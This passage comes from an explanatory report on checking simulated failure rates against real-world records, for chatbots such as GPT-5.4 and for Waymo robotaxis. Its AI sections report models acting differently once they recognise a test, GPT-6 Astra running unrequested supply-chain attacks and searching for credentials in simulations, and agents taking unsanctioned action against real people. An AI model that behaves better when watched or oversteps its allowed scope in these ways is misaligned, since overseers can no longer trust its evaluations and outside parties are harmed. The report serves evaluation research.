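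However, the simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although the simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. In categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer in 8 of 11, but a developer learns which categories those are only after release. A match between forecast and outcome also doesn't prove that either rate is correct. If the checking model misses half of the failures both times, the two rates can agree and both be half the true value.

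The largest error involved a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. If $r(X\to Y)$ is the rate when model $X$ continues conversations from model $Y$'s deployment, and $r(X)$ is the real rate for $X$, then

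$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, which don't reflect later changes in how people used ChatGPT. The second is the error from simulating the model's surroundings imperfectly. Over these few months, the second caused most of the large errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

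Old conversations are less useful for estimating a new model's failure rate when the model can do new things. OpenAI argues that simulating more traffic finds more kinds of misbehaviour. A larger sample helps find rare failures in existing uses, but it can't include a new tool or application, which has zero probability under the old distribution. Even in existing uses, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI's study also excluded business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

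Agents that use tools are harder to simulate because each action can change what the next tool returns. In a separate experiment on programming tasks from OpenAI's employees, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. Another model, asked to tell simulated runs from real ones, mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code and other records, this rose to 49.5 per cent, about the same as guessing. The original run helps less, they note, when the new model takes a very different path, and an unusual failure may begin with such a departure.

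### Models that recognise a test

A driving system can respond to simulated images differently from real ones, but a language model can also reason that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Suppose that a model fails once in 10,000 runs when it believes it is in a test and once in 100 runs otherwise. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and mistakes 5 per cent of real requests for tests, its failure rates are

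$$0.99\times10^{-4}+0.01\times10^{-2}\approx2\times10^{-4}\quad\text{in testing}$$

$$0.05\times10^{-4}+0.95\times10^{-2}\approx9.5\times10^{-3}\quad\text{in use}$$

The real rate is 48 times the measured rate, even if the requests are otherwise identical. Importance sampling cannot correct this by reweighting the tests, because reweighting works only if the agent chooses actions by the same rule in tests and in real use. An analyst can meet this condition by treating the clues that reveal a test as part of the input. But if every test contains such clues, the test distribution gives zero probability to inputs without them.

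Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by showing complete runs to GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was a test. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from conventional test suites as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. The model may detect more when asked than it notices while working. In its written reasoning, it mentioned being tested in 26.8 per cent of runs designed to detect scheming and 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

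Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog warns that a model may misbehave in use if it wrongly believes that nobody is monitoring it. It adds that if a model's good behaviour in tests depends mainly on what it thinks earns a reward, its behaviour after release is unclear.

### The conditions behind a 29.2 per cent attack rate

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unrequested supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack targets software that other programs depend on. Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

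The 29.2 per cent figure is the probability of an attack given a particular security task, set of instructions and simulated internet. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this kind of activity. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra completed attacks only occasionally.

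AISI considers the main limitation of the result to be that the model may have known it was in a simulation. The direction of the error is unclear, because a model that suspects a test might behave more carefully, or might attack more readily if it thinks nobody can be harmed. AISI believes Astra could attempt such behaviour outside a simulation. Other models have done so. In an AISI incident report, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge. Of the 19 actions in those runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers disabled, took two.

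To convert 29.2 per cent to a rate per task in use, an analyst would need to know how often users give Astra similar tasks and how often the safeguards would stop an attack. If one task in a million were similar and the safeguards stopped nine attacks in ten, the rate would be about $3\times10^{-8}$ per task. Both figures are invented, and changing either could change the rate by orders of magnitude.

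A different set of tasks reversed the ranking of the two newer models. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal tasks, which produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed attacks nearly five times as often as Sol. The two tests also counted different things, and even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

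## Comparing simulated failure rates with crash and disengagement records

OpenAI could check its forecasts for GPT-5.4 soon after release, because people send a chatbot so many messages that even rare misbehaviour appears quickly. Crashes take longer to accumulate, but robotaxi fleets have now driven far enough for developers to measure some crash rates well. These measurements give developers an estimate of the deployment failure rate that does not depend on a disturbance model.

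### What a fair comparison requires

Simulated and recorded failure rates are comparable only if they count the same events. Simulators often count every contact between vehicles, whereas police records contain only reported crashes. Suppose a simulator predicts 2 contacts per million miles, and only 22 per cent of contacts are serious enough to report. It then predicts 0.44 police-reportable crashes per million miles, which is close to a fleet's recorded rate of 0.5. Comparing all 2 contacts with the 0.5 recorded crashes would wrongly suggest that the simulator overestimates the crash rate by a factor of four.

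Crash rates also depend on less obvious rules about which crashes count. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes rates that leave out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, such as when a driver swerves around a robotaxi and hits a lamp post. The rates also leave out crashes into a robotaxi waiting in a valid parking space. Police data treat such vehicles the same way, so these rules are reasonable for comparisons with human drivers, but a simulator that counts crashes provoked by the agent, even without contact, would give a higher rate.

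The field record should also come from the software version that the developer simulated. If version $v$ drove $m_v$ miles at a failure rate of $\Lambda_v$, the fleet's record estimates the average

$$\bar\Lambda=\frac{\sum_v m_v\Lambda_v}{\sum_v m_v}$$

When a fleet's records combine several software versions, an old version that drove most of the miles can dominate the average failure rate long after an update. If the fleet drove on different roads or in different weather from the simulated car, the analyst has to recalculate the simulated rate using how much the fleet drove in each condition.

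Finally, both rates need the same denominator. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles of traffic, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. According to Waymo, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. A robotaxi company divides its crashes by the miles of its own cars only, so its rate should be compared with 3.3.

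### How many miles a test takes

Suppose a simulator predicts a failure rate of $\Lambda_0$ per mile and the agent then drives $m$ miles. If the prediction is right and failures occur independently, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda=\Lambda_0 m$. The analyst uses this distribution to find the smallest count that the agent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of reaching, and rejects the prediction if the agent reaches it.

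With $\lambda=10$ expected failures, the critical count is 16. If the simulated rate is correct, the fleet has 16 or more failures with probability 4.9 per cent. If the true rate is twice the simulated one, the expected number is 20, and this probability rises to 84 per cent. Ten expected failures are therefore about enough to detect a doubling with the usual 80 per cent power. Reaching that number takes 10 million miles at a simulated rate of $10^{-6}$ per mile and a billion miles at $10^{-8}$.

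A rough formula covers other ratios. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever its mean. To detect a true rate $r$ times the simulated one, the two square roots have to differ by $(1.645+0.842)/2=1.24$, so

$$\lambda\approx\left(\frac{1.24}{\sqrt r-1}\right)^2$$

| True rate, as a multiple of the simulated rate | Expected failures needed | Miles at $10^{-6}$ per mile | Miles at $10^{-8}$ per mile |
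|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 3 | 3 | 3 million | 300 million |
| 2 | 10 | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1.5 | 31 | 31 million | 3.1 billion |

A tenfold underestimate of the failure rate shows up quickly, because even two failures are suspicious when the simulator predicted 0.3. Overestimates take longer to detect. Showing that the true rate is half the simulated one requires a record long enough for the simulator to predict about 20 failures.

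A fleet with no failures at all still provides an upper limit. The chance of seeing none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\Lambda m}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $\Lambda m=3.0$. The 95 per cent upper limit is therefore

$$\Lambda\le\frac{3}{m}$$

which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Ten million miles without a failure rule out rates above $3\times10^{-7}$ per mile. Getting the limit down to $10^{-8}$ takes 300 million miles. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, cite a similar calculation by Kalra and Paddock, who concluded that demonstrating the reliability of automated cars could take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions.

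These calculations assume that the simulated rate is exact. If it is uncertain by a factor of two, a field rate twice the simulated one is no evidence against the simulator. Clustered failures also increase the number of miles needed, as clustered sightings of wrong-way drivers did.

### Crash reports without mileage

American companies have had to report crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021. California has required reports of test-vehicle crashes since 2014 if they involve a death, an injury or property damage of any amount. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined the federal reports from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how much work it took to make those reports comparable with police records.

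The institute began with 1,692 records, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. It removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as records that involved cars with the automation switched off, events away from public roads, or no real crash, which left 736 crashes. The researchers then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and only 22 per cent met that standard. A deployed airbag counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not.

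Before an amendment in 2025, the reports had to include even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Waymo estimates that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. The amendment brought the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, but a fall in the number of reports after 2025 could come from the rule change.

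Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

Ignoring these problems can reverse a conclusion. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) found one accident per 42,017 miles for automated test cars, compared with about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. The table applies three adjustments in turn, using the 22 per cent share from the later IIHS study, Waymo's average of 1.8 vehicles per crash, and the IIHS estimate that half of all human crashes go unreported.

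| Adjustment | Automated cars, miles per crash | Conventional cars, miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42,000 | 500,000 |
| Count only police-reportable crashes of automated cars | 190,000 | 500,000 |
| Count every vehicle in a conventional crash | 190,000 | 280,000 |
| Add unreported conventional crashes | 190,000 | 140,000 |

The adjustments turn a twelvefold disadvantage into a small advantage. They are too crude to show which cars were safer, since the 22 per cent share comes from other fleets in other years. Abdel-Aty and Ding cite another analysis, which compared only police-reportable accidents in Mountain View from 2009 to 2015. Google's cars had 2.19 per million miles, and human drivers had 6.06.

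### Waymo's record

Waymo cars without a human driver were involved in 64 crashes that IIHS judged reportable over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places and years was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. With 64 crashes, sampling error alone gives a 95 per cent range of about 60 to 76 per cent for that difference.

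This range leaves out the uncertainty in judging which crashes were reportable. If the researchers should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would be 37 per cent. The comparison also likely contains an error that understates the reduction, because the human figure includes only crashes that drivers reported, while the Waymo figure includes those that a reasonable person would have reported.

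Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but the sample was small. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two further limits. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study, although 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often drive empty, which lowers the injury rate without making collisions less likely.

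Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026. They count crashes regardless of fault and exclude freeways from the human benchmark:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
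| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The injury benchmark includes an upward adjustment for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported. Without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 per cent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit its cities.

The benchmark also accounts for most of the difference between cities. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human benchmarks are 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo adjusts each benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the reported reduction depend on a model of human crash risk.

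All these comparisons are between autonomous cars and human drivers. A low crash rate relative to human drivers is not evidence that Waymo's simulator is accurate, because a company could have a safe car and a simulator that overestimates its crash rate tenfold.

To test a simulator, an analyst needs only Waymo's crashes and miles, not the human benchmark. The injury rate is based on about 180 crashes, so its sampling error is about 15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and an analyst could detect even a modest error in a predicted injury rate. For serious injuries, the published figures imply only about 3 crashes, which would be consistent with a prediction of about 0.6 to 8.8.

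Restricting the test to one software version makes it much weaker. Waymo's total grew by roughly 220 million miles in the 18 months after the IIHS study, or 12 million a month. At the average rate, a version in use for one month would have about eight injury crashes, slightly too few to detect a doubling reliably. For a failure with a simulated rate of $10^{-8}$ per mile, detecting a doubling would take nearly seven years at 12 million miles a month, and the company would surely have changed the software by then.

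Comparing types of crash could help to locate a simulator's errors. Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half, compared with about a sixth of the human benchmark. IIHS found that Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40 per cent less often. How well a simulator predicts the crashes that Waymo cars still have therefore depends heavily on how its simulated drivers react when a robotaxi brakes in front of them. As in the red-light example, neither log replay nor drivers with a fixed reaction time would give the right rate.

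### Why disengagements are harder to interpret

Test cars with a human driver on board also produce records of *disengagements*, which occur when the automation switches itself off because of a fault or the test driver takes control for safety. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) examines early reports to California. According to Abdel-Aty and Ding, the paper attributes 56 per cent of disengagements to system failures, 27 per cent to the driver's initiative and 10 per cent to road infrastructure.

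Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a company can measure their rate with much less driving. But the rate depends on when the company tells its drivers to take over. Suppose two companies test identical software that would crash once per million miles if nobody intervened. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, which happens 200 times per million miles. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, which happens 5 times. The first company's disengagement rate is 40 times as high, although its software is equally dangerous and its test drives are probably safer.

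A company can lower its disengagement rate by improving its software, but also by choosing easier roads or programming the software to carry on in situations where it used to hand over control. The rate may also fall because drivers intervene less as they come to trust the system.

The number of disengagements that would have ended in a crash is more useful. An analyst can estimate it as for near misses, by simulating each situation without the takeover and adding up the crash probabilities. The crash rate without a driver also includes the crashes that happened with the automation in control. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this approach as public-road driving with counterfactual simulations. Because the situations are real, the analyst doesn't have to guess how often they occur. However, the simulator still has to predict what the software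 and the other drivers would have done next. In the example, the two companies would get the same answer only if the simulator correctly gave almost all of the 200 cautious takeovers a crash probability near zero. Overestimating those probabilities by an average of 1 percentage point would add two crashes per million miles and triple the estimate.

A disengagement rate also has no direct counterpart after release, because a driverless car has nobody on board to take over.

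### Predictions checked against later driving

To test a simulator directly, a developer would publish a predicted crash rate for a particular software version, release that version, count its crashes using the same definition of a crash, and compare the two rates. Few such comparisons for driving systems seem to be public. Companies may make them internally, but *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* notes that their disclosures about testing are limited and that the details are often inaccessible.

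Waymo comes closest to having both simulated failure rates and real-world records to compare them with. In a 2020 document, it explains that it uses simulated deployments to estimate collision rates, which it compares with human benchmarks before a release. It argues that neither simulation nor real driving is sufficient alone, and that simulation is accurate only if the company verifies it against the real system. Waymo's public safety data cover what happened after release, but the company compares its cars' record with that of human drivers instead of with its earlier predictions.

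Waymo has also reconstructed real fatal crashes in simulation to find out how its software would have behaved. Waymo (2023) cites these reconstructions as evidence that its software can reduce deaths, alongside the record of its first million driverless miles, which included two collisions that human drivers would typically report to the police. Reconstruction estimates the share $s$ of human crashes that the software would avoid. The crash rate on the road is

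$$\Lambda_A=(1-s)\,\Lambda_H+\Lambda_{\text{new}}$$

where $\Lambda_H$ is the human rate and $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$ is the rate of crashes that a human driver would not have had. Reconstructions of human crashes contain no information about $\Lambda_{\text{new}}$. If $s$ were 0.9 and new kinds of crash added 8 per cent of the human rate, the overall reduction would be 82 per cent, the same as with $s=0.82$ and no new crashes.

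Even whether Waymo reduces deaths overall is hard to check. At the national rate of one fatal crash per 99 million miles, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes in the distance Waymo has covered. Detecting a rate half as high would take about 2 billion miles, in which human drivers would be expected to have about 20 fatal crashes.

The University of Michigan's tests of Autoware produced a simulated crash rate but no field rate. In 2025, Sun and colleagues estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, and Part II of the Michigan team's later study gives 3.01. Sun and colleagues compared their figure with a human rate of 1.86 per million miles, which is almost exactly the national rate when each crash is counted once. A rate that counted each crash once for every vehicle involved would have been a fairer benchmark, although Autoware would still have crashed more than a thousand times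 as often as human drivers.

The Michigan team also drove a real Lincoln with Autoware around the Mcity track. The other vehicles were virtual, and the software received their exact positions. The team describes the car's various crashes as consistent with the simulation but gives no crash rate. At one crash per 332 miles, a track test of about 3,300 miles could detect a doubling of the rate. Such a test would mainly check the simulated car's physics and control, because the real car faced the same simulated drivers, and an error in their behaviour would affect both the simulated and track crash rates.

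Agreement between two rates can also be accidental. The simulation by Chen and colleagues produced 1.3 crashes per million miles for automated cars, almost equal to the 1.28 that IIHS later calculated for Waymo. But the simulation counted every collision, while the IIHS figure leaves out minor ones. If only 22 per cent of the simulated collisions were reportable, the comparable simulated rate would be about 0.3. The simulated cars also followed a statistical model of recorded driving and did not run Waymo's software.

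The forecasts that OpenAI finalized before releasing GPT-5.4 are a better template for such a test, even though they concern a chatbot. A robotaxi company could publish forecasts of injury crashes in the same way, with a separate prediction for each type of crash.

### Disturbances that the field revealed

Field records can also reveal situations that a simulation left out or made too rare. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami while it improved its software for construction zones and flooded roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. Anderson's *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (2026)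 reports that Waymo again paused freeway driving nationwide in November as its cars struggled with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Waymo told FOX Business, in *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, that its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Such a common class of situation can still include a rare and dangerous kind. Suppose one construction zone in 10,000 is a closed freeway ramp and the software drives into half of these. It would fail in only 1 of 20,000 construction zones, which might look acceptable in a test of the whole class, but a car would enter a closed ramp about every other day. If the simulator's construction zones never included a closed ramp, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

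The flooding failure was similar. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA found that the software might slow for standing water without stopping on roads with higher speed limits. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Because the sensors had detected the water, a simulation that tested only whether the car could detect water would have missed the fault.

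Waymo has not disclosed whether its simulations lacked these situations, made them too rare or predicted the wrong response. The fix would be a new scenario class in the first case, a better estimate of how often the situations occur in the second, and a more faithful simulator in the third. Waymo could find out which applies by rerunning the recorded events in simulation and checking how much probability its nominal model gave to similar ones.

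Many of these failures barely affect the crash statistics. A car that enters a closed construction zone without hitting anything adds miles but no crash, and an empty car that drives into floodwater causes no injuries. A pause also changes the later record, because the fleet's failure rate can fall without any improvement in the software once the cars avoid freeways and flood-prone roads. Analysts who compare that record with a simulation have to remove the same conditions from the simulation.

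### The claim that 90 per cent of crashes happen in ordinary conditions

By contrast, the Michigan team's Part I argues from field data that testing should not focus mainly on rare cases. It states that over 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes occur without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. It cites Abdel-Aty and Ding for this figure, but their text does not contain it.

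The claim may combine two of their results. About 5 per cent of the automated-vehicle accidents happened at work zones or places disrupted by an earlier incident, and 1.8 per cent involved inattention or poor driving. If the two groups don't overlap, 93 per cent of the accidents remain, and these include many conditions that a tester might not call ordinary. For example, 11 per cent of the accidents happened in rain, and only 73 per cent in clear weather.

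The data are also a poor guide to how fully automated cars fail. Of the 2,100 records, 1,001 come from driver-assistance systems that a person has to supervise. The others come from more highly automated cars, but a human was often driving these too. Abdel-Aty and Ding's figures imply that about 44 per cent of those in rear-end collisions with conventional cars were under manual control. In 79 per cent of these collisions, the conventional car ran into the automated one, which can easily happen in ordinary road and traffic conditions.

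Work zones and traffic disruptions appeared in 5 per cent of the automated-vehicle records and 1.3 per cent of the human ones. Automated cars may handle these conditions worse, or they may only drive through them more often. The study compares crashes with other crashes and does not measure how many miles either group drove in each condition. The same limitation applies to its most striking result, an odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk, which Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret as a higher accident risk for automated cars.

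Driving conditions that account for few of a fleet's crashes can still have a high crash rate per mile. If work zones make up 0.5 per cent of a fleet's miles and 5 per cent of its crashes, the crash rate per mile is about ten times as high inside them as elsewhere. A developer planning to expand onto roads with more construction would need that rate, and calculating it requires records of both the crashes and the miles driven in work zones.
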